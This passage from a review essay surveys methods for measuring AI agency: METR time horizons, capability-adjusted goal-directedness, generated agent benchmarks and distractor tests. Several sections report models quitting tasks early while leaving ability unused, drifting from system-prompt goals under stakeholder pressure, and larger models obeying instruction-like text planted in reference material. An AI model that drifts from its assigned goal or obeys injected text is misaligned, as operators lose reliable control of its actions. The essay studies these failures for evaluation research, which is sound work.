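The harshest version of this criticism is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that METR bases its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. METR replies in its note that task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even fairly large errors in individual times have little effect on the trend. The reanalysis supports that reply. But the criticism still applies to a safety threshold set at, say, 40 hours, because that depends on the level of one model's horizon rather than the trend.

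### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks limit the resources an agent can use, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake.

These omissions matter more for agency than for coding ability. An agent has no reason to plan its spending if it can't run out of money, or to check before it acts if it can undo every error. A careful agent and a reckless one that is good at programming could therefore receive the same time horizon on the suite.

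METR doesn't dispute that the tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. On its live page, it reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original suite, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. METR argues that the trend isn't peculiar to its own tasks, because horizons grow exponentially in other domains too. Witkin replies in a comment at Transformer that the other benchmarks share the same weaknesses: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI developers train their models hard on all of them. Agreement between the benchmarks is weak evidence if the same errors affect each one.

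Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of task. METR's January note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software and research tasks, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real work inside AI companies are also far below those projected from METR's chart. A statement such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of task.

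### Demanding 80% or 95% success

When METR put Claude Mythos Preview on its chart in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had broken the measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the existing tasks still had plenty of headroom if METR required 80% success, and more if it required 95%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a large gap between standards for Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

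Marcus is right that 50% is a low standard for anyone who wants to rely on the work. METR itself wrote in its January note that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. But the proposal has several difficulties as a way of restoring lost information.

METR derives the 80% and 50% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. If a model improves only on its hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes shallower and its 80% horizon can fall. METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other method it compared. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so using the 80% horizon instead cannot change the ranking or separate tied models.

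An evaluator could avoid the curve by measuring success directly on tasks of each length, but that takes many more tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a model passes more than 80% of tasks of a given length, the evaluator needs at least 14 different tasks and no failures. Under the same conditions, showing a pass rate above 95% takes 59 tasks, and above 99% takes 299, in line with METR's figure of about 300. The January suite's 228 tasks cover about 16 doublings of task length, an average of 14 per doubling, so the suite could barely support an 80% horizon measured this way. Running the same tasks again would not help, because the evaluator needs to estimate success on tasks of the same length outside the suite.

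Broken tasks impose another limit. If they keep every model from scoring above 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon will be zero, as METR points out in its January note.

Demanding more reliability also changes which tasks matter. At a slope of 0.4, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 95% horizon of about six minutes. Evaluators who adopted the 95% standard would therefore be comparing how often models fail six-minute tasks, which hardly require an agent to keep track of a goal, recover from a dead end or revise a plan. They would gain useful headroom for measuring reliability, but they still couldn't use the suite to tell which model handles a week's work better.

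A fixed standard raises a further problem, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose experts complete only 60% of week-long tasks. A model that also completes 60% has matched them but would fall short of an 80% standard. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore recommends comparing models with human success rates at each task length, and argues that horizons at fixed success rates probably understate progress towards human level. This comparison needs the human data that METR's suite lacks, and those data would have to record how often experts fail as well as how long they take when they succeed.

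### Whether expert time measures agency, knowledge or length

METR had a reason related to agency for choosing task length. In its post announcing the 2025 paper, METR observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps. If so, longer tasks are harder mainly because they require more sustained pursuit of a goal.

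Under METR's definition, the length of a task also depends on whether the work can be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. For the same reason, METR does not count a search for a few facts in ten million words as a long task. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This rule keeps dependence between steps in the test, and that dependence is a large part of what makes an activity agentic.

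Whether length is hard for models because of those dependent steps is another matter. Suppose agents fail at a constant rate for each hour of expert time, as they would if tasks were chains of equally difficult steps. The chance of success would then be

$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is nearly four hours. METR's fit put it at little more than one. Some of this difference comes from the shape of METR's curve, since the alternative fits tend to raise the 80% horizon and lower the 50% horizon. But it also suggests that some short tasks contain an obstacle the model can't get past, while some long ones contain none.

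Results for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. METR's live page lists its horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Roughly two thirds of the variation between runs came from which task GPT-5 was attempting. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have passed nearly all of these tasks about half the time. The horizon summarizes this mixture reasonably well, but it can't show what the failed tasks had in common.

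Models may succeed at some long tasks because they already know what an expert has to look up. METR says that agents need to look up less than experts do and can often write code in one go. If an expert spends three hours reading documentation and one hour using it, a model that already knows the documentation faces something closer to a one-hour task. Its success still counts as success on a four-hour task, so a gain in recall appears on the chart as a gain in sustained work.

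Perception also affects time horizons. METR attributes the much shorter horizons for visual computer use partly to models' poor perception. Having to look at a screen doesn't make a model 40 times less persistent, so differences in horizon between those domains mostly reflect something other than persistence. Money is no better than time as a general measure of difficulty. METR's January note mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid software jobs, and its author still doesn't know why.

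An evaluator could separate knowledge from sustained work by timing two groups of experts on the same tasks, and giving only the second group a guide to the background knowledge each task needs. The model would attempt the tasks with and without the guide. If the guide cuts the experts' time from four hours to one and the model's pass rate stays the same, the model probably had the knowledge already, and the tasks did not test its ability to pursue a goal for four hours. If the model's pass rate jumps, its earlier failures came largely from missing knowledge. A task's length is most likely to reflect agency when the guide helps neither the experts nor the model.

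## Experiments that make goal-seeking tasks harder

The time experts need for a task reflects many sources of difficulty without separating them. A tester who builds the environment can change one source and keep the rest the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which had to find its way across a grid.

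The model receives the whole grid as text, with a symbol for each cell showing whether it is a wall, an open cell, the goal or the model's own position. It moves one cell up, down, left or right, receives the updated grid, and moves again. Its instructions are to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

### Grids of known difficulty

Arghal and colleagues generated grids in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15 cells, and at six wall densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. They made ten grids for each combination and gave the model ten attempts at each. They counted a move as optimal if it began a shortest route from the model's current position, which they determined with the standard A* search algorithm. In the runs that they later compared with the model's internal map, the share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids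 to 67% in mazes.

Scoring each move keeps information that a pass rate would lose. An attempt ends once the model has made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route requires. A wrong move usually takes the model one step further from the goal, so if a fraction $p$ of its moves are optimal, it gets closer by about $2p - 1$ steps per move. To arrive in time it needs

$$1.5\,(2p - 1) \geq 1$$

which means that $p$ must be at least 83%. If errors are independent, a model at 90% will reach the goal on most long routes and a model at 75% will run out of moves on most of them. As routes get longer, pass rates move towards the ceiling or the floor, while accuracy per move can still separate the models.

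The researchers also rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the grid size, wall density and shortest route length. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of the measures changed significantly, and the smallest p-value for success or accuracy was 0.18. A sample of that size would probably reveal an average difference of a sixth of a standard deviation, but not a much smaller one. So the model's results don't depend much on the direction it has to travel. But this check can't show that large grids measure the same trait as small ones, because a rotated 15×15 grid is as hard to read as the original.

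Arghal and colleagues also made the task harder by covering the grid with fog that lifted only around the agent, but this clearly required a different skill. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and its reasoning almost never referred to its earlier moves. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends. The researchers left the foggy grids out of the main study because they could not distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

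Even on the visible grids, some of the decline may come from the test settings. The researchers tested only one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and ran it at low reasoning effort because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning about large or dense grids within 10,000 tokens.

Another variant tests instrumental reasoning by blocking the way to the goal with a locked door, so the model must fetch a key first. The model succeeded in every attempt, and 99% of its moves were optimal. This test has no headroom for stronger models. It also requires little reasoning about means, because the instructions explain that the model has to pick up the key before it can open the door. A harder version could omit this explanation or put the first key behind a second door.

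In the version that kept the key but removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. It made few wrong moves, but three quarters of them led towards the useless key.

### What the model's internal map adds

A wrong move can mean the model isn't pursuing the goal well, or that it has misread the grid. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict what each cell contains from the model's internal activations. Together, the predictions form a map of what the model has apparently registered. The best probes identified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly. Even on 15×15 grids, they placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but they located walls poorly.

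The researchers then calculated the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

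On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. On the largest grids, 21% of all moves were wrong. Misreading the grid could explain about 13 of those 21 percentage points, leaving 8 or 9 unexplained. On the smallest grids, less than 3% of moves were wrong, and misreading leaves about 1.4 points unexplained. Larger grids therefore produced more errors of both kinds, and an evaluator who looked only at behaviour would have blamed all of them on either weak goal pursuit or weak ability.

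But the 58% figure needs a baseline. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some wrong moves will be optimal on a faulty map by chance. A fair comparison would use maps with the same number of errors in random places. The model's moves also fit the true grid better than they fit the decoded map at every grid size, which suggests that the probes recover the model's information about the grid only imprecisely. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but part of that improvement is automatic, because more positions make more moves count as optimal.

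Probes can also detect information that the model does not use. To test whether the information affects the model's moves, the researchers replaced activations from one grid with activations from another in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's chosen move in 456 runs, but replacing them in all layers at once always did. The information that guides the model's moves is apparently spread over many layers, so the probes' maps remain indirect evidence about the causes of its errors.

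### Comparing results with ability

Probing requires access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. The goal-directedness measure of Everitt and colleagues makes a similar distinction using behaviour alone, by comparing a model's result with what its skills would allow.

Suppose five blocks measure 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.8 and 9.2 centimetres, and a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 18. If the model measures well enough to find the two tallest blocks nearly every time, full use of its capability would give 18 centimetres. If its towers actually average 16.5 centimetres, it has achieved half of the possible gain over random towers, and its goal-directedness is

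$$\frac{16.5 - 15}{18 - 15} = 0.5$$

A score of 0 means that the model did no better than random actions, and a negative score means that it did worse.

The tallest-tower task is one of four, each of which breaks down into skills that the researchers could test alone.

| Task | What the model must do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
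| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, split the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers command by command | The three above, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All five |

Besides replacing some of the model's building commands, the environment adds an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to a fifth of its replies in the last two tasks.

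Nobody can directly observe the result that full use of a model's skills would give, so Everitt and colleagues simulate it. For the tallest-tower task, the simulation works as follows:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's actual runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Choose the two blocks that look tallest after these errors.
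4. Record their true combined height.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

The simulation uses the same blocks as the real runs, so a lucky or unlucky draw affects both sides of the comparison. The other tasks need more steps of the same kind. For instance, the simulated planner considers only as many arrangements as the model managed to list when repeatedly asked for one more.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly,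 but when it also had to plan the arrangement, it did no better than models that were weaker at building.

Longer conversations didn't explain the drop in measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat taller towers when the instructions encouraged it, but they were still well below the height its skills allowed. It built shorter towers when told that its answer didn't matter.

The models ranked in a similar order on all four tasks, and in roughly the same order on two other tests of persistence. One counted how many measurements a model took when measuring was the whole task. In the other, a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. This agreement is some evidence that the measure captures a general tendency, but all the tests use blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the construct would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

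All eight models are long superseded, and no published study appears to have applied the formula to newer ones since. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The broader pattern has still persisted. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that agents competent at the parts of a task do not reliably succeed at the whole. Agents that make most of their tool calls correctly, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, still often fail overall. Such failures could come from poor coordination as well as unused ability.

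### Whether the measure has a ceiling at 1

A score of 1 is the maximum by definition, because it means that a model is fully using its capabilities. A score above 1 would mean that the evaluator had underestimated those capabilities. The formula cannot rank models that all score 1, which is appropriate if they really are fully using their capabilities.

A model can score close to 1 with little effort. In the five-block example, a model that measures each block only once usually finds the two tallest. Its towers average about 17.7 centimetres, so it scores about 0.9. Measuring each block carefully and repeatedly can therefore raise the score by only about 0.1.

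A tester could use more of the scale by making the readings noisier. If the typical error doubles from 10% to 20% of a block's height, the single-reading model's score falls to about 0.7, while a model that takes four times as many readings as before keeps its precision. However, added noise tests little more than whether a model keeps taking readings.

The subtasks can also hide a lack of effort. Suppose a model is careless even when measuring is its only task, so the simulation predicts 17 centimetres instead of 18. The same 16.5-centimetre towers now give it a score of 0.75. If it were equally careless in both settings, it would score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. That seems reasonable for a test that takes a minute, but a model could be just as lazy on small tasks as on large ones.

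They also warn that a score of 1 applies only to one way of dividing the task. Several models scored 1 on the cognitive-effort task and less than 1 on others. So this measure also saturates, and the remedy is to find tasks that reward a model's full ability. Simply making tasks harder won't help, because that lowers both the model's actual result and the best result its skills allow.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

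An earlier paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), defines goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, without estimating ability. The definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goals gives each direction a 50% chance. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for some mistakes, can predict better. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement in the average logarithm of the probability given to its actual moves. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability $p$, this comes to

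$$\log 2 + p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

This measure has a ceiling for each task but no ceiling common to all tasks, because the maximum grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each. Over ten such choices, a perfect mouse would score 6.9 and the 80% mouse 1.9. The 80% mouse then scores higher than a perfect mouse with a single choice, but only because its maze is longer. Dividing by the maximum fixes this comparison and gives the 80% mouse 0.28 in both mazes, but it also restores a ceiling at 1.

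MacDermott and colleagues calculated a goal-directedness score for an agent that always moved optimally in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, making it easier to reach, the score fell. If many ways of behaving lead to a goal, reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it. A harder task therefore gives better evidence of a goal, even if every model passes it.

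The two definitions give different scores to an agent that tries hard and fails. A model that measures blocks badly but makes full use of its estimates can score 1 on the later measure, but it would score low on the earlier one because its choices look close to random to an observer who assumes it wants tall towers. Everitt co-wrote both papers, and the later one criticizes the earlier approach for failing to separate goal-directedness from capability. The earlier definition is also harder to apply, because calculating its score requires running many alternative policies in the environment, which may be impossible for complex tasks. The published experiments use simple grid policies instead of language models.

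Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They grant that adjusting for capability could in theory prevent some mistakes, such as concluding that a system doesn't want to act when it can't. But the result still depends on how precisely the tester describes the goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the same match can be a success by one description and a failure by the other.

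Good instructions can reduce this problem. In the grid experiment, the instructions specify arriving in as few steps as possible, so a model that takes a detour hasn't fully achieved the goal even if it arrives. But instructions can't remove goals that come from training. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that aim very consistently, so a low score shows only that it fell short of the goal the tester set.

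### Sequence problems of calculable difficulty

Grid and block tasks have a known best solution, but a tester still has to run models on them to find out how hard they are. José Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* describes C-test ONE, a test in which each item's difficulty is calculated before any strong model attempts it. Each item is a sequence that the model must continue by five terms. One example begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N. These are the first letters of the elements' chemical symbols in order of atomic number, so the next term is N, from Na for sodium.

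The difficulty depends on how much help a small reference model needs to continue the sequence correctly. Hernández-Orallo measures it in bits:

$$Kt = \min_{\text{hints}} \left( -\log_2 P(\text{hint} \mid \text{sequence}) + \log_2 \tau \right)$$

$P$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to the text of a hint after seeing the sequence, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens it needs to work out the continuation with that hint. A hint with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the difficulty. If the reference model then needs a thousand tokens, that adds 10 more, for a total of about 30. The formula combines the two this way because a solver who tried every hint in order of probability would need roughly $2^{30}$ steps to succeed, and each further bit would double that number.

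Software generates the items with the help of a language model and filters them. It keeps an item only if the rule gives the same sequence each time, no similarly simple rival rule gives a different continuation, and the reference model can solve the item with a hint. Of 151 generated items, 51 passed all checks with Qwen3-14B as the reference model.

Twelve models then took the test, from very small ones to GPT-5.6 Sol. Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Measuring difficulty in bits improves on item response theory (IRT) in one respect, because IRT gives practically the same difficulty to all items that no model has solved.

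The difficulty scale has no fixed upper limit, but the hardest certified item is at 380 bits. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, drops below a third at 190 bits. That leaves a wide range for testing stronger models, though Hernández-Orallo calls it bounded and sparse. The range also depends heavily on the reference model. With Phi-4-reasoning, which is similar in size to the original reference model, the range above GPT-5.6 Sol runs only from 178 to 187 bits, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B there is none. A tester can generate a harder sequence, but can't certify it unless the reference model solves it with a hint.

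The number of bits is also only an upper estimate, because someone may find a hint that needs fewer. Many items needed more bits with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen3-14B, partly because hints that worked for the larger model failed for the smaller one.

Continuing a sequence involves no actions, so C-test ONE does not measure agency. Hernández-Orallo calls the reliance on sequences a limitation and explains that the aim was to show that the approach works. He suggests moving next to interactive worlds such as small games, and calculating difficulty from the winning solution instead of the game's description. This matters because a game like Go has short rules but no short winning strategy. He also expects that games generated this way would give more robust tests than existing batteries such as ARC-AGI-3, and that searching existing tasks for simpler solutions or rival answers could expose weaknesses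 in those tasks.

Even then, extra bits would mostly mean extra search. A game that takes a thousand times as much search to beat is not a thousand times better at showing whether an agent sticks to its goal. The tester would still need to compare each model's play with its ability to search, as the block-stacking measure does.

### Generated tasks for agents

Several groups already generate interactive tasks at chosen levels of difficulty. The most informative example, *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), builds office and industrial workflows in seven simulated settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Its generator turns reusable procedures into pieces of work and links them, so that one piece needs the output of another, draws on the same resources, or has to be redone when circumstances change. The generator makes a task larger by adding more linked pieces.

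A rule-based program then solves every task with the same tools the models use, which shows that each task is possible. A task's size is the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results, and it ranges from about 64,000 to 1 million. Liu and colleagues ran five models on 1,050 tasks, 210 at each of five sizes, and recorded both complete success and the share of smaller goals achieved within each task.

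| Model | Full success, smallest tasks | Full success, largest tasks | Smaller goals achieved, smallest tasks | Smaller goals achieved, largest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 94.3% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 92.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 80.9% | 34.1% |

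The larger tasks restore a great deal of headroom, and they also measure something that the small ones hardly measure. Gemini and DeepSeek had similar success rates on the smallest tasks, and with 210 tasks each, the four-point gap is within chance. On the largest tasks, DeepSeek succeeded three times as often as Gemini, which is far beyond chance. If a single ability determined success, two models that were level on the small tasks would stay roughly level on the large ones, however difficult or discriminating those were.

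Goal-directedness may account for part of that. Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which the model submitted a final answer and failed. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks, and 54% on the largest, the model had achieved less than a quarter of its goals and left more than half of its permitted tool calls unused. These models stopped early, much like the models that took one reading of each block.

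Dividing the last column of the table by the one before it gives a rough capability-adjusted score, assuming that random actions achieve no goals and that each model could in principle achieve the same share of goals on large tasks as on small ones. The scores are 0.77 for Grok, 0.63 for DeepSeek, 0.52 for Qwen, 0.42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.23 for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest rate of full success at both sizes, but it scores above Gemini because the share of goals it achieves falls proportionally less as the tasks grow.

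These ratios probably overstate how much ability goes unused, because they reflect everything that gets harder with size, not only poor goal pursuit. In a linked workflow, one early mistake can block many later goals. The test software also summarizes a run's history once it reaches 200,000 tokens, so a model on the largest tasks has to work from summaries or look things up again. To isolate effort, a tester could run the large tasks with an automatic checklist of unfinished work, or test each model separately on coordinating pieces that are already complete.

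Making tasks larger can also make them too hard. No model fully completed any of the largest research or manufacturing tasks, so full-completion rates can't rank the models on those tasks.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) starts from τ²-Bench, a nearly saturated test in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user in the airline, retail and telecom industries. The TASTE method samples varied sequences of tool calls, keeps those that a language model judges plausible, and writes a customer's request around each one. Test designers usually work in the opposite order, writing a scenario and then working out which tools it requires. TASTE then makes the simulated customer vaguer and less cooperative, and adds misleading records such as a fully booked flight on the desired route.

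Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 82% to 94% of the original tasks but only 28% to 61% of the new ones. The new tasks also contain more than twice as many distinct combinations of tools, so they better represent what such an agent might have to do. However, the method introduces unfamiliar tool combinations and unhelpful customers together. Handling the combinations is arguably part of pursuing a goal in this setting, but coping with the customers may depend more on conversational skill. TASTE first produces a plain version of every task with clear instructions, so a tester could compare results on the plain and hardened versions to see how much of the drop each change causes.

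TASTE's method of checking tasks also limits its headroom. Before hardening a task, TASTE has an agent attempt the plain version with partial hints about the solution, and it regenerates or replaces tasks that the agent repeatedly fails. This removes impossible tasks, but it can also remove valid ones that are too hard for the checking agent. SkillHorizon avoids that limit because its rule-based program doesn't need to be as capable as the models under test, but someone has to write a new one for each setting.

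Many generators raise several kinds of difficulty together. *Agentick* (2026) produces 37 kinds of task, many of them set in grid worlds, at four levels of difficulty. Depending on the task, a higher level may bring a larger grid, more objects, more randomness and a longer route. Average success for four agents fell from 55% at the easiest level to 17% at the hardest. An agent trained by reinforcement learning outperformed GPT-5 mini on the easy tasks, with 61% success against 49%, but did worse on the hardest, with 10% against 19%. Because several kinds of difficulty changed at once, these results don't show which of them reversed the order.

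*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) controls task length and distractors separately. An agent fills in hidden slots by querying a small database. The number of slots sets the length of the task, and another setting adds up to ten misleading candidates. A tester can therefore lengthen the task with no misleading candidates and measure how well a model keeps going when nothing else has become harder.

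## Experiments with distractors, competing goals and forbidden shortcuts

A tester can also put pressure on a model without making its task longer. Adding irrelevant material tests whether the model keeps working from the right information. Adding a competing goal tests whether it keeps pursuing the original one. Adding a useful but forbidden shortcut tests whether it will break rules. Each addition can reveal differences between models that all complete the task without it, but it also gives them new reasons to fail.

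### Irrelevant text and unneeded tools

For recent models, padding a question with nonsense hardly changes the average score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of them. But some questions became much harder for a model and others easier, which the researchers measure as instability:

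$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. If that chance falls from 80% to 60% on one question and rises from 60% to 80% on another, average accuracy stays the same but the instability is 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues subtracted the instability that random sampling alone produces. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the remaining instability was 2.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.3 for Mistral Large 3, though their ordinary accuracies were only five points apart. On the 10% of questions where the padding did the most harm, accuracy fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 47 for Mistral Large 3.

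However, the padding affected different questions for different models, and the correlation between models' changes averaged zero. Item response theory gives each question a single difficulty, so it would treat these changes as noise. The models also answered single questions with little or no reasoning, whereas an agent has to carry information from one step to the next.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how distraction affects the information a model carries from one step to the next. At each of 400 steps, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had to copy a code, add two numbers, flag any code it had seen before, and write a running count of the records. Without distraction, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before every step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding stayed below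 1%. Giving the model a list of the codes already seen, which should have helped, also made the count go wrong in all 20 runs.

The model apparently got each count by adding one to its previous answer. When Serval altered one past count by 10, the model carried the error forward in every run. When a reminder of the correct count came before each message, the model recovered within two steps. The irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none of 20 runs with reminders from the start. In a task scored only pass or fail, losing track of this one number could look like a failure to pursue the goal.

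Agents that use tools face more kinds of disturbance, such as faulty tool results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modified customer-service and search tasks while trying to keep every task solvable. Across 24 models, success rates fell by about a fifth of their original values. On τ²-Bench without disturbance, Qwen3-Max with reasoning turned on scored 87% and GPT-5.2 scored 81%. When tools returned faulty results, Qwen3-Max scored 56% and GPT-5.2 scored 61%. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs, so the change in ranking is only suggestive.

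Failed tool calls did the most harm, and they mainly test whether an agent can recover from an error. Redundant text did relatively little, so most of that drop in scores doesn't measure attention. Wang and colleagues also tuned the disturbances to cause errors in one reference model, which may make them unusually hard for models with similar weaknesses.

Distracting material that resembles the task can lower success more than random text does. In Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), *Lost in the Noise*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on retail customer-service tasks fell from 75% to 70% with a random document added, 40% with an unrelated chat, and 25% with misleading material written to resemble the task. On airline tasks, the same three additions had similar effects, reducing success from 52% to between 40% and 44%. A model that accepts a plausible but misleading record may get the answer wrong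 even while paying close attention.

Extra tools are another kind of distractor. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) mixes the correct tools into lists of 20 or 30, so testers can change the number of wrong options without changing the task. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found that one model's success fell by 8 points when it was given all 1,168 tools in the catalogue instead of a curated set, and by 20 points when search software chose eight tools for it. The second drop measures the search software more than the agent, because the software often left out tools that the task needed. *ToolMATH* (2026) varied both the tools and the number of reasoning steps. Distractor tools that resembled the right ones increased errors, especially on longer problems, but the number of steps had a larger effect.

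Some distractors affect stronger models more. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models were worse at ignoring instruction-like text in reference material. In item response theory, such a task can have negative discrimination, meaning that the chance of passing falls as general ability rises. The task would spread out the scores of leading models, but the differences would reflect how well they judge which text to obey.

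### Competing goals and goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a temporary subgoal that takes over from the main goal.) In their test, a model manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the instructions given before the conversation, sets a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, the model buys and sells stocks while receiving news articles and stakeholder emails that promote a competing goal such as profit, but none contains a direct order to change its goal.

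The main score, drift, measures how much the share of the budget going into suitable stocks falls under this pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2. When the system prompt only stated the goal, the four models tested drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was cutting emissions. Adding that this was the model's only goal greatly reduced the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of the role, since a fund manager would normally listen to stakeholders.

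A second version tests instrumental reasoning. The model first pursues profit as a temporary means to its goal of cutting emissions, and must notice when the fund is large enough to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

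Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the model's history. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Replacing the model's own past actions with random strings caused more drift as the history grew. This suggests that models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

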